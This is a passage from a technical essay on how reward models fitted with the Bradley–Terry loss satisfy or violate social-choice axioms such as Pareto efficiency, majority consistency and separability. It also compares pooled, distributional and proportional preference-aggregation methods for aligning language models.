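For the Bradley–Terry model the corresponding rate is zero. The union of two balanced datasets is balanced too, so the fit ranks by total wins throughout, and wins add up. A small example shows how the two models differ:

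| | First dataset | Second dataset | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | 3–2 | 3–2 | 6–4 |
| b against c | 4–1 | 2–3 | 6–4 |
| c against a | 2–3 | 4–1 | 6–4 |

In the first dataset a and b have six wins each, and in the second they have four each, so the Bradley–Terry fit ties them throughout. The Thurstone–Mosteller fit puts b about 0.006 above a in both datasets. In the merged data all three alternatives are in the same position and must tie, so b loses its lead and the Thurstone–Mosteller model narrowly violates separability.

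### No method can have both

One reviewer of the paper by Noothigattu and colleagues asked in the published reviews whether any other method satisfies all four axioms, or whether a more general conflict explains the failures. Taken literally, the four definitions are satisfied by a trivial method that always gives every alternative the same utility. It satisfies Pareto efficiency, monotonicity and PMC because they all permit ties, and separability because no alternative is ever ahead.

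The small example above shows that no method can satisfy both separability and a stronger version of PMC that rules out ties. The majority order is a, b, c in the first dataset and c, a, b in the second. A method that follows these orders ranks a above b in both datasets, so separability requires a above b in the merged data. Renaming a to b, b to c and c to a in both datasets leaves the merged counts unchanged, because they form a perfect cycle, but the same reasoning now requires b above c. Renaming once more requires c above a, and no ranking can meet all three requirements.

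People with consistent opinions can produce these data, so the argument also applies to ranked ballots. In the first group of five, three people rank a > b > c, one ranks b > c > a, and one ranks c > b > a. In the second group, three rank c > a > b, one ranks b > c > a, and one ranks b > a > c. Scoring rules are separable because the points from each group add up, so no scoring rule can satisfy PMC. Noothigattu and colleagues credit this result to a 1983 book by Hervé Moulin.

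Separability is also more restrictive than it looks. Noothigattu and colleagues cite a 1995 theorem by the economist Roger Myerson, which shows that only linear methods, such as adding up points, satisfy it. For tournaments, Csató studies a stronger form of separability that also preserves ties. Csató proves that if a method satisfies this form, treats all players alike and ties them whenever every result is a draw, then matches between other players cannot affect the order of a and b. Such a method cannot correct for the strength of opponents.

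A method can therefore satisfy at most three of the four axioms in a useful way, and two simple rules do so. The last column adds self-consistency, the tournament condition that gives credit for equal results against stronger opponents.

| Method | Pareto efficiency | Monotonicity | PMC | Separability | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry fit | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
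| Wins minus losses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Copeland's rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Copeland's rule satisfies the strong form of monotonicity because an extra win of a over b can change only the majority result for that pair, which affects no other alternative's score. On these four axioms, both simple rules do better than the fitted model. The comparison does not count how well the fitted model adjusts for an unequal schedule.

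Weakening separability also avoids the impossibility. Ge and colleagues consider a version that applies only when the two datasets produce the same complete ranking. Kemeny's rule satisfies both PMC and this weaker separability. It satisfies the latter because a ranking that agrees with the most comparisons in each dataset also agrees with the most in the two combined.

### Defect or sensible compromise

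Noothigattu and colleagues do not regard their counterexamples as pathological. They describe the failure of PMC as a trade-off in which the model reflects a strong preference but contradicts a majority elsewhere, and they call the fit to the merged data "perfectly sensible". They consider PMC and separability less universally desirable than the two axioms the models satisfy, although the counterexamples may point to settings where utility models are unsuitable.

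This defence is convincing for small datasets from a single source. In the PMC example, a's majority over b depends on one answer out of five. The misfit between the data and the Bradley–Terry model is also unremarkable, since the usual likelihood-ratio statistic is about 2.0 and data generated by such a model would give a larger value roughly 15 per cent of the time. A statistician who trusts the model has good reason to think b is better.

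The same defence fails when every count is ten times larger. The fitted utilities do not change, but the statistic rises to about 20, a value that would occur in fewer than one in 100,000 datasets if the Bradley–Terry model were true. The model is then clearly wrong, so b's first place is no longer the best estimate of a hidden order. One can still defend the result as a way of weighing everybody's answers, as Borda's supporters do. The food donation project added that Borda tolerates errors in predicted votes. But these are arguments about what makes a compromise fair, and the model's fit no longer supports them.

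Most later work on language models holds that a rule should agree with the majority. Xiao and colleagues argue that a desirable rule should satisfy at least one of three majority conditions, including PMC, and they treat the failure of reward modelling to do so as a puzzle. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) cites similar failures as a reason to doubt that the Bradley–Terry model suits alignment. Such failures are more serious if only first place matters. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which one response beats every other by a majority, yet a language model trained to the limit on the fitted reward always produces a different one. In the uniform sample above, the Bradley–Terry fit makes this kind of error in one case out of twelve.

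Xiao and colleagues also describe a fix that replaces the counts for each pair with a single comparison, won by the alternative the majority preferred, and fits the Bradley–Terry model to these comparisons. Every pair then counts once, so the fit ranks alternatives by their number of majority victories, as Copeland's rule does, and satisfies PMC. If the majorities form a ranking, the top alternative is unbeaten, so a finite estimate requires a penalty on large utilities. This penalty does not change the order.

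The repair also discards the margins, so in the example with results of 3–2, 3–2 and 10–1, b's lopsided win over c counts for no more than a's narrow win over b. If one person changes their answer about a and b, those two trade places at the top.

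## Reward models that read features: which theorems survive

In the 2020 theorems, each alternative has its own utility, which is impractical for language models. Developers need scores for responses that nobody has compared, and a response in the training data may appear in only one comparison. If it won that comparison, its fitted utility grows without bound, like an unbeaten player's. People also usually compare only responses to the same prompt, so nothing links the utilities of responses to different prompts. A reward model avoids these problems by computing the score from the text, so each comparison also changes the scores of other responses.

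Ge and colleagues analyse the simplest model of this kind. A list of d numbers, its features, describes each response x, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(x) = θ1x1 + θ2x2 + … + θdxd

The loss is the same as before, but fitting adjusts only the weights θ. In a real reward model, the final layer similarly weights a long list of numbers that a language model computes from the prompt and the response. Training usually adjusts that language model too, whereas Ge and colleagues keep the features fixed.

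Fixed features rule out many rankings. In an example from *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, three alternatives have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them from highest value to lowest, and a negative weight reverses that order, so a linear reward can produce only two of the six possible orders.

### Unanimous preferences

Pareto efficiency, which Ge and colleagues call Pareto optimality, requires the fitted reward to rank a above b if every voter does. The 2020 proof of this property swaps the utilities of a and b and leaves all the others unchanged. When the reward depends on shared features, changing their weights usually cannot produce that swap, and Ge and colleagues prove that the guarantee no longer holds. In their setting, each voter ranks all the alternatives by a weighted sum of the same features, so the data are balanced and a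 linear reward could reproduce any one voter's ranking.

The theorem concerns the loss ℓ(d) on a comparison when the loser's reward exceeds the winner's by d. It requires ℓ to be non-negative, to fall below ℓ(0) somewhere, and to be either strictly convex or both convex and nondecreasing. For every such loss, there are data on which the fit violates both Pareto efficiency and PMC. The Bradley–Terry, Thurstone–Mosteller and hinge losses meet these conditions.

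The proof starts from three alternatives with two features each: a at (2, 1), b at (1, 1) and c at (0, 0). Sixty per cent of voters rank them a, b, c and the rest rank them c, b, a. The Bradley–Terry fit gives the first feature a weight of about 0.27 and the second a weight of zero, so the rewards are 0.54, 0.27 and 0.

Ge and colleagues then add a near-duplicate of each alternative. The copy of c, called c′, has slightly less of the first feature and slightly more of the second. Everyone prefers c′ to c, the majority because they like the second feature and the minority because they dislike the first. The fitted weights reflect neither reason, so they rank c above c′.

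The unanimous votes for c′ over c hardly affect the weights, because the two alternatives are so close that any moderate weights give them almost the same reward. The loss on that pair stays near ℓ(0) whichever has the higher reward. The votes on distant pairs, where the voters disagree, determine the weights.

The published proof contains an error that *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* describes as correctable. The proof's weights for the majority would wrongly rank c above c′, but a larger weight on the second feature fixes this.

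Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that four alternatives are enough for a counterexample, because only one of the three original alternatives needs a near-duplicate. Three alternatives with two features are safe unless they lie on one line. When they don't, the weights can produce any gaps between the rewards, so the utilities are unconstrained again.

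Another of their examples has only one voter, so disagreement cannot be the cause. In one version, a is at (1, 0), b at (0, 0) and c at (−0.1, 0.1), and the voter cares twice as much about the second feature as the first, so the voter ranks the alternatives a, c, b. If the fitted weights could grow without limit, multiples of the voter's weights would reproduce every answer and bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. But if the weight vector must have length 1, the Bradley–Terry fit is about (0.998, 0.055), which puts b above c. The feature differences between a and the other two are seven or eight times as long as the difference between b and c. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit on length to a budget divided between the features, and comparisons with longer feature differences have more influence on the best division.

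A strong enough penalty on large weights gives the same result. With free utilities, such a penalty was harmless. When voters disagree, the loss itself limits the weights, because a large gap between two rewards increases the loss if many voters chose the option with the lower reward.

Hollender and Kraiczy are mainly interested in voters that are written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Some developers have people or AI systems compare responses according to principles like these. In a Pareto violation, a response that is less helpful and more toxic than another would get the higher reward. Hollender and Kraiczy consider unanimity more relevant in this setting because a few principles can easily agree, while a large group of raters seldom does.

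In all these constructions, the alternatives in the reversed pair have nearly identical features. The reversal is harmless if they are also nearly equal in quality. But two responses with similar features can differ in something important, for example if one of them gets a number wrong.

### Monotonicity with one feature

Monotonicity can fail with a single feature. The following example does not come from the literature. Let the feature be 0 for b, 1 for a and 2 for x. Suppose that in ten comparisons per pair, b beat a 6–4, a beat x 6–4, and b and x tied 5–5. The Bradley–Terry fit gives the feature a weight of −0.13, so the order is b, a, x.

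Now suppose a wins five more comparisons against b. The weight rises to 0.03, and the order reverses to x, a, b. Alternative a has passed b, as it should, but it has fallen behind x, even though a has a 6–4 record against x and none of the new comparisons involved x.

This happens because a win of a over b always raises the weight, and a higher weight raises x's reward twice as much as a's. The 2020 theorem required a to gain on every alternative, which shared features no longer guarantee. With fixed features, a's reward still cannot fall relative to b's, for the same reason as with free utilities.

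The failure weakens the incentive that Noothigattu and colleagues saw in monotonicity. A person who answers "a over b" is sure to help a against b, but may also lower a relative to a response they like less.

### Majority preferences

PMC and separability fail even with free utilities. Free utilities are the special case of a linear reward in which every alternative has its own feature, so both axioms also fail for linear rewards in general.

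With free utilities, the Bradley–Terry fit already violates PMC on one-sixth of the balanced datasets in the earlier calculation, so violations on balanced data are not new to the result of Ge and colleagues. Their example shows that shared weights can also cause a violation on their own. If 70 per cent of the voters hold the majority ranking of the six alternatives, free utilities reproduce that ranking exactly, but the linear fit still puts c above c′.

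A reward model that reads features may also be unable to express the majority ranking. Ge and colleagues give an example with three voters and seven alternatives in which a linear reward can express each voter's ranking but not the majority ranking. Their version of PMC imposes no requirement in such cases.

Ge and colleagues show that the repair that counts a single win per pair, for the majority's choice, still satisfies PMC when rewards are computed from features, provided a linear reward can express the majority ranking. But it is no longer Pareto efficient, and neither is any other rule that returns a linear reward and uses only the majority verdicts.

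The proof uses nine alternatives with four features. Eight of them have a value of 1 or −1 on one feature and 0 on the rest, and the ninth, c\*, has 1/5 on every feature. A majority prefers c\* to each of the others. But no weights can put c\* first, because its reward is always below the largest absolute weight, and one of the other eight has exactly that reward. Some alternative must therefore rank above c\*. For any such alternative, Ge and colleagues can find five voters who produce the same majorities and all prefer c\* to it. A rule that uses only the majorities gives the same ranking for all these electorates, so it contradicts a unanimous preference in at least one of them.

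Kemeny's rule similarly keeps PMC but loses Pareto efficiency when it is restricted to rankings that a linear reward can produce. The general theorem on losses does not apply to Kemeny's rule because the rule's loss, a count of disagreements, is not convex.

Ge and colleagues offer another rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, that satisfies both conditions. It fills the ranking one place at a time. An alternative is eligible for a place if some linear reward could put it there without contradicting the places already filled or any unanimous preference. The place goes to the eligible alternative that beats the most others in pairwise majority votes. The rule also ranks first any alternative that most voters rank first, and a winner stays first if voters move it up in their rankings.

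The rule requires the unanimous preferences and the winner of each pairwise majority vote, and a few comparisons per person reveal these only approximately. It also assumes that a linear reward can express every voter's ranking. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* points out that without this assumption, the rule may be unable to fill even the first place in its ranking. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and do not claim that the rule outperforms existing reward models.

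### Violations in simulated and real data

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, simulated the six-alternative example with noisy answers and between 5 and 2,000 comparisons per pair. The shares of runs in which the linear Bradley–Terry fit violated Pareto efficiency and PMC both rose with the amount of data. With 2,000 comparisons per pair, every run violated both. More data cannot remove the violations because the best fit itself violates both axioms, though noise in small samples can produce a fit that avoids them.

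The leximax rule never violated Pareto efficiency, which was one of its constraints, and it met PMC in every run with 100 or more comparisons per pair. With 2,000 comparisons per pair, both methods ranked alternative *a* first, so the choice between them would not have mattered to someone who wanted only the best of the six alternatives.

Ge and colleagues built that example to produce a failure, so the simulation does not show how common violations are. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* counts violations in real rankings from an experiment in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic for deliberation. Each test combined 500 of these groups, giving 2,000 statements, and an existing language model supplied 768 fixed features for each statement.

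The paper compares the linear Bradley–Terry fit with two methods of its own, which add a positive or negative bonus to each statement's reward. A linear program finds the smallest total bonus that makes the rewards agree with every unanimous preference and every majority. Where majorities form a cycle, it drops enough of them to break the cycle. Each bonus applies to one particular statement, so a new statement's reward comes from the weights alone. One version of the program therefore also penalises pairs that the weights alone put in the wrong order. The table shows how often the weights alone reversed a preference.

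| Method | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed | All pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry fit | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Smallest total bonus | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| Smallest total bonus, with penalty | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

If each statement had its own utility, the Bradley–Terry fit would not have reversed any unanimous pair, because each group ranked all four of its statements. The 2.24 per cent reversal rate therefore comes from making all the statements share one set of weights. But the features are not the only cause, since other weights on the same features reverse only 0.44 per cent. Some of the majority reversals would probably remain even with separate utilities, because the fit would then rank each group's statements by the Borda count.

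These figures come from the same pairs the methods fitted. With 768 weights for about 3,000 pairs, the lower rates may partly reflect overfitting, and they do not show which method would rank new statements better.

### Richer reward models

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that reward models can still violate both Pareto efficiency and PMC when a polynomial of any fixed degree replaces the weighted sum. Their theorem covers losses that are strictly convex, bounded below and increasing at zero, including the Bradley–Terry loss. The violations can occur with only two features and three voters, two of whom agree on everything.

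For polynomials of degree k, the construction has two near-duplicate alternatives and k(k + 1) others. All the voters agree on how to rank the near-duplicates, but they disagree about every other pair. Hollender and Kraiczy choose the positions so that a linear function gives the alternatives the best possible rewards when the near-duplicates coincide, and they include enough alternatives that no other polynomial of degree k gives the same rewards. When the near-duplicates move slightly apart, the best polynomial stays close to the linear function, which ranks them in the wrong order.

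A similar construction shows that small neural networks with one hidden layer can violate Pareto efficiency. Hollender and Kraiczy find that, for any fixed width of two or more, the violation occurs under some limit on the size of the network's parameters. The number of alternatives in the construction grows roughly with the cube of the width, from 27 for a width of two to about 1.5 million for a width of 100. They conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the architecture behind language models.

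Both theorems fix the model and then construct data that it is not flexible enough to fit freely. For a fixed dataset, a sufficiently flexible model avoids the problem. According to *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, a linear reward can express any ranking of m alternatives if there are at least m − 1 features and the alternatives' feature vectors are not specially aligned. The utilities of those alternatives can then vary freely, so the 2020 theorems apply to them.

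A reward model with billions of parameters may be in this position on its training data. That would protect unanimous preferences among responses in the data, but not among new responses, which reward models are mainly meant to score.

### Evenly spread comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy also keep the linear reward and change the data. When voters have linear preferences, only the difference between two responses' features matters, so each comparison is in effect a vote on a direction in feature space. Pareto efficiency can then apply to every direction, including those that no comparison covers. It requires that if all voters like a direction, moving a response in that direction raises its reward.

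A linear fit provably meets this requirement if the comparisons cover all directions uniformly and all have the same length. The loss must also be convex, never decreasing, bounded below and increasing at zero, and at least two voters must have different directions of preference.

With such data, for fitted weights of a given length, each voter's loss depends only on the angle between those weights and the voter's own, and a smaller angle means a smaller loss. Suppose the fit gave a negative score to a direction that every voter likes. Reflecting the weights to make this score positive would keep their length the same and reduce their angle to every voter's weights. Every voter's loss would fall, so the original weights were not the best fit. The swap argument of 2020 has the same form, since exchanging two utilities is also a reflection. That exchange is always possible when each alternative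 has its own free utility, but with shared weights the argument needs symmetrical data.

Covering all directions evenly does not by itself prevent Pareto violations under the Bradley–Terry loss. If the lengths of the comparisons vary with direction, two voters with unequal weights can still produce a violation, even if the lengths trace a nearly circular ellipse.

PMC can fail even when the lengths are equal, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable in this setting. If the voters form two groups with different directions of preference, PMC requires the fit to adopt the larger group's direction exactly. If one group grew from 49 to 51 per cent of the voters, the result would switch entirely to that group's direction, though a compromise might be better.

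Real comparisons are unlikely to be this regular, since they depend on which prompts people write and which responses a model produces. Developers can easily equalize the lengths by dividing each feature difference by its length, which does not change any linear voter's preference. They might have to give some comparisons more weight or collect new ones to even out the directions. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons a finite dataset would need for the guarantee to hold.

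## From one model per person to pooled annotators

The designers of the moral-judgment systems had to decide openly how to handle disagreement. The kidney project pooled everyone's answers in one fit, the Moral Machine system averaged individual models, and the food project let individual models vote. Standard reward modelling pools everyone's comparisons. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe a typical pipeline that fits one Bradley–Terry model to comparisons from users with different preferences, which yields the utilities of a "mythical" representative user. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, also assumes a single Bradley–Terry model for all users. The Chatbot Arena leaderboard makes the same assumption when it ranks language models by a single fit to users' votes.

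Developers also use other signals. Anthropic had raters judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and later introduced Constitutional AI, in which written principles guide the comparisons. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that chatbots with user accounts can draw on custom instructions and stored memories. These descriptions come from outside researchers and don't establish how much a pooled reward shaped any particular model of 2026. Rawat adds that when the labels come from an unrepresentative group of contractors, pooling them amounts to an implicit aggregation rule that nobody chose.

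### Disagreement that the data do not record

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects an answer but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions the annotator was following. Their main theorem assumes that comparisons cover all pairs uniformly and that each alternative can have its own utility. The Bradley–Terry fit then ranks alternatives by their average chance of beating the others, which is the Borda count.

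Mathematically, this is Zermelo's 1929 tournament result applied to shares averaged over the hidden context. The proof also covers fits that penalize large utilities. The interpretation is new. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute split results to hidden context, which may be lasting disagreement between people as well as noise.

They also work out how the fit handles strength of preference. The Borda count replaces each person's utility for an alternative with the alternative's percentile in that person's ranking, then averages the percentiles across people. The Moral Machine system averaged the utilities themselves. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise college applicants, most of whom have no use for information about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose the information lowers utility by 1 unit for 80 per cent of users and raises it by 10 units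 for the other 20 per cent. Average utility rises by 1.2 units, but the pooled fit ranks the information below other content because it loses 80 per cent of the comparisons.

No other way of fitting the same data would reliably do better. The comparisons would be the same if the low-income students gained only 2 units, but the information would then lower average utility by 0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in general that comparisons with hidden context cannot identify the order of average utilities. The fit does recover that order if people's deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every alternative, under a mild condition on that distribution.

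The pooled fit can give a different order from both the majority and average utility, even when those two agree. In the earlier example, six of the ten people rank the alternatives a, b, c, three rank them b, c, a, and one ranks them c, b, a. If the six value their first, second and third choices at 10, 1 and 0, and the other four value theirs at 1, 0.5 and 0, the majorities and the average utilities both give the order a, b, c, but the pooled fit still puts b first.

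The food project's vote was also a Borda count, but the charity could weight its stakeholders unequally, and it could have switched to another voting rule. In pooled data, each person's weight depends on how many questions they answered, and a developer without a record of who gave each answer cannot change the weights afterwards.

The Borda result also has limits. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the fitted reward depends on which comparisons the dataset contains. If majority preferences form a cycle over three alternatives and the dataset omits one pair, which pair is missing determines which alternative ranks first. Ge and colleagues note that a linear reward cannot always reproduce the Borda ranking.

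Siththaranjan and colleagues propose models that give each alternative a distribution of utilities. One version is Thurstone's model with a separate variance for each alternative, where a large variance is a sign of disagreement. They tested their models on an Anthropic dataset in which half the labels concern helpfulness and half harmlessness, but did not include this distinction in the models' input. The table shows how often a reward model scored an unsafe answer above a safe one on prompts designed to defeat safety training, and how often its scores matched human judgments of helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

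| Reward model | Training labels | Unsafe answer scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, ordinary score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is the 1st percentile of an answer's distribution, so an answer scores badly when the two kinds of label conflict on it. The improvement comes from this caution, since without it the distributional model did worse than the standard one. The experiment tested only the scores and did not train a chatbot on them.

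### One annotator per comparison

The Borda count violates PMC, but Xiao and colleagues prove that the usual reward modelling loss satisfies it and ranks a Condorcet winner first if exactly one annotator labels each pair of responses. They argue that reward modelling usually satisfies PMC in practice, because most datasets have only one annotator per comparison.

The reason is the same as for their repair, which keeps only the majority's choice on each pair. Each pair counts once, so the fitted model ranks alternatives by their number of wins and recovers the labels' order whenever the labels form a ranking. Xiao and colleagues find that Pareto efficiency fails under the same assumption. But their definition treats a single label as unanimous, so no method could satisfy it when three labels form a cycle.

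The assumption is closely related to Rajkumar and Agarwal's 2014 low-noise condition, which requires the majority winner of each pair to also have the larger row total. Single labels that form a ranking always meet this condition. The 2014 condition concerns the underlying probabilities, so it guarantees the right order as comparisons accumulate, whereas the result of Xiao and colleagues concerns the labels in the dataset, which may not represent the people they came from.

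*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* gives an example in which two of five people rank three colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. The majority order is blue, red, green, but red has seven pairwise wins to blue's six, so the low-noise condition fails and a fit to everybody's answers puts red first. If each pair instead goes to one person drawn at random, the three labels reproduce the majority order 36 per cent of the time, form a cycle 24 per cent of the time, and put red first the remaining 40 per cent of the time.

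The theorem guarantees that the fit agrees with the labels whenever they form a ranking, but the fit seldom agrees with the five people. Asking more of them about each pair would give better evidence about the population, but it would also move the fit towards red, and the guarantee would no longer hold. The theorem is therefore a weak explanation of why reward modelling works well. Xiao and colleagues attribute the use of one label per pair to cost, and recommend their repair if developers collect several.

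The guarantee also requires little in typical datasets. When a prompt has only two responses, PMC requires only that the annotator's choice score higher. The labels may rarely form a ranking when a prompt has many responses. In the extreme case where annotators are evenly divided on every pair, the 21 labels on seven responses form a ranking in about one in 400 datasets.

### Output in proportion to opinion

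A language model produces a distribution over responses, so it does not have to pick one winner. Xiao and colleagues suggest that if three voters in five prefer one of two responses, the model might produce it 60 per cent of the time. Their most demanding axiom, group preference matching, extends this idea to people whose pooled preferences do not fit any Bradley–Terry model. It divides them into groups that such a model can represent, then averages the groups' distributions, weighted by group size. They prove that the result does not depend on the division when everyone gives a complete ranking. Each person can therefore be treated as a separate group, and each response's probability is then the share of people who rank it first. Voting theorists call this rule random dictatorship, because it is equivalent to drawing one voter at random and following that voter's first choice.

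The standard fit violates this axiom, and so must any method that uses only pooled pairwise shares. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that these shares do not determine how many people rank each alternative first. If one person ranks the alternatives a, b, c and another ranks them c, b, a, every pair splits 1–1. The rankings b, a, c and c, a, b produce the same splits, but the first choices are then b and c instead of a and c.

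Kim and colleagues therefore aim for approximate proportionality, which they define by two axioms. Population-proportional alignment requires each response's probability to be at least α times the share of people who rank it first, where α is positive but may depend on the preferences. Population-bounded manipulability limits what a group with the same first choice can gain by misreporting. If the group makes up a share w of the population, its favourite's probability cannot exceed γ₁w + γ₂, where γ₁ is positive and the two constants add up to 1, so a group smaller than the whole population cannot make its favourite certain.

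Their method uses the fact that the share of people who rank a response first cannot exceed the share who prefer it in its worst pairwise comparison. It takes that second share as the response's upper limit and sets the probabilities in proportion to the limits. In the example with ten people, the limits are 60 per cent for a, 40 for b and 10 for c. They add up to 110, so the probabilities are about 55, 36 and 9 per cent, compared with true first-place shares of 60, 30 and 10. The method also satisfies probabilistic versions of monotonicity and Pareto efficiency, and limits a misreporting group to (w + 1)/2.

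With M responses, no method based on pairwise shares can guarantee an α above 2/M for every population, so the worst-case guarantee weakens as M grows. Proportionality also rules out always choosing a Condorcet winner, since that would leave every other group with no share of the output. Kim and colleagues add a parameter that moves the method gradually from proportional output towards a rule that elects a Condorcet winner.

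On comparisons simulated from 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, standard RLHF chose films that beat a random film 77.8 per cent of the time, but its α was zero. The proportional method achieved an α of 0.49 and a win rate of 59.9 per cent. Its win rate was lower because output that represents minority tastes must include films that most people like less.

The proportional method's advantage was smaller when Kim and colleagues trained a language model with three billion parameters, using GPT-4.1 in place of human judges. On preferences about writing style, α was 0.50 for the proportional method and 0.38 for DPO, with nearly equal win rates. On preferences about the level of expertise, the values were 0.14 and 0.13. They attribute the smaller difference partly to noise in how GPT-4.1 classified the responses. Their axioms also depend only on first choices, so they don't require giving any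 probability to a compromise that everyone ranks second.

### Written principles as voters

Another way to recover separate voters is to have principles such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness vote instead of people, as Hollender and Kraiczy do. The Anthropic dataset in the table above then pools two voters' answers, and the hidden context is which voter gave each answer. A developer can remove the problem by recording the principle behind each label and fitting a separate model for each principle, much as the food project did for its stakeholders.

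The conditions have different implications when there are so few voters. With two equally weighted principles, a pair has a majority only when both agree, so PMC applies only if they agree on every pair. With three principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and safety, PMC can require a method to rank a more helpful and more honest response above a safer one, however dangerous the first may be. Developers have good reason to reject that requirement. Pareto efficiency is easier to defend, although reward models that score responses by their features can violate it.

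Unlike people, principles also have no claim to fair treatment, so there is much less reason to require proportionality. Somebody must still choose the principles and their weights, which raises the original question of whose preferences count in another form.

### Another test for noisy votes

The food project chose Borda partly because it tolerates errors in predicted votes. Work on distortion gives a different answer about which rule withstands noise. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility that any alternative offers to the average utility the rule achieves. Gölz and colleagues let each person have their own utilities between 0 and 1, and assume that each person answers by a Bradley–Terry model in which λ multiplies the utility gap, so a larger λ means less noise. The table gives bounds for large electorates, with m alternatives and c = (1 + e^(−λ))/(1 − e^(−λ)),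 which is close to 1 unless λ is small.

| Rule | Distortion |
|---|---|
| Maximal lotteries | λc/2 |
| Borda | At most λc, and close to λ or more when λ is large |
| Copeland | At most λc, and close to λ or more when λ is large |
| Plurality | At least about half the smaller of e^λ and m |
| Random dictatorship | Grows in proportion to m when λ is large |

Maximal lotteries choose a distribution over alternatives that no other distribution beats on average. They underlie Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), an alternative to RLHF. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) gives the upper bounds for Borda and Copeland. Its Borda bound improves on an earlier one that grew with λ². At λ = 5, people almost always answer correctly when the utility gap is as large as possible, and Borda and Copeland both achieve at least a fifth of the best average utility.

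The core of the argument is a bound on one person's vote. Let u be the person's utility for w and v the utility for z. Because the S-shaped curve lies between two straight lines for gaps from 0 to 1, the chance of choosing w minus the chance of choosing z is at most

λu/2 − v/c

If w wins the majority vote, the average of the left side over all voters is at least zero, so the average of v is at most λc/2 times the average of u. A Copeland winner either beats the best alternative directly or beats an alternative that does at least as well against it, and this extra step loosens the bound by at most another factor of two. For Borda, Alipour and Goyal apply similar bounds to the totals over all opponents.

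In virtual democracy, noise could only make a prediction worse, but here some noise is useful because a person with a weak preference answers less consistently than one with a strong preference, and the vote shares reflect the difference. As λ grows, this information about preference strength disappears and the distortion rises.

The criteria also differ. Kahng and colleagues tested whether prediction errors change the ranking, and Borda did better than rules that satisfy PMC. Borda has the same upper bound on distortion as Copeland, which satisfies PMC. An alphabetical ranking passes the first test perfectly but has unlimited distortion, because the first name on the list may be worthless to everyone.

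Using distortion requires assuming that different people's utilities are comparable on one scale. Alipour and Goyal also see a mismatch, because distortion judges rules by ratios of utility while voters respond to differences. If everyone values one option at 0.02 and another at 0.002, the first is ten times as good, but at λ = 5 it wins only 52 per cent of the votes.

Low distortion and proportionality can also conflict. Suppose that ten equal groups each have a favourite worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, while an eleventh alternative is worth 0.9 to everyone. If there is little noise, random dictatorship almost always picks some group's favourite, which gives an average utility of about 0.1, whereas the eleventh alternative would give 0.9.

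RLHF training also keeps the language model close to its original version. Gölz and colleagues show that under this restriction the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with λ, so the favourable bound for Borda does not extend to the whole of RLHF. In their examples, a response can get a high Borda score by beating responses that the original model rarely produces, rather than its real competitors. NLHF keeps the bound of λc/2 even with the restriction.

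A high average can still leave a minority badly served. Brodkey and colleagues obtain the λc/2 bound for every group in a chosen collection at once, as data accumulate, even if the groups overlap and each user answers only one question. Their method lets the distribution of responses depend on the user's groups. In a test that simulated comparisons from people's ratings of four coffees, distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF. The method requires data on each user's groups during both training and use, which an anonymous pool of comparisons does not contain.
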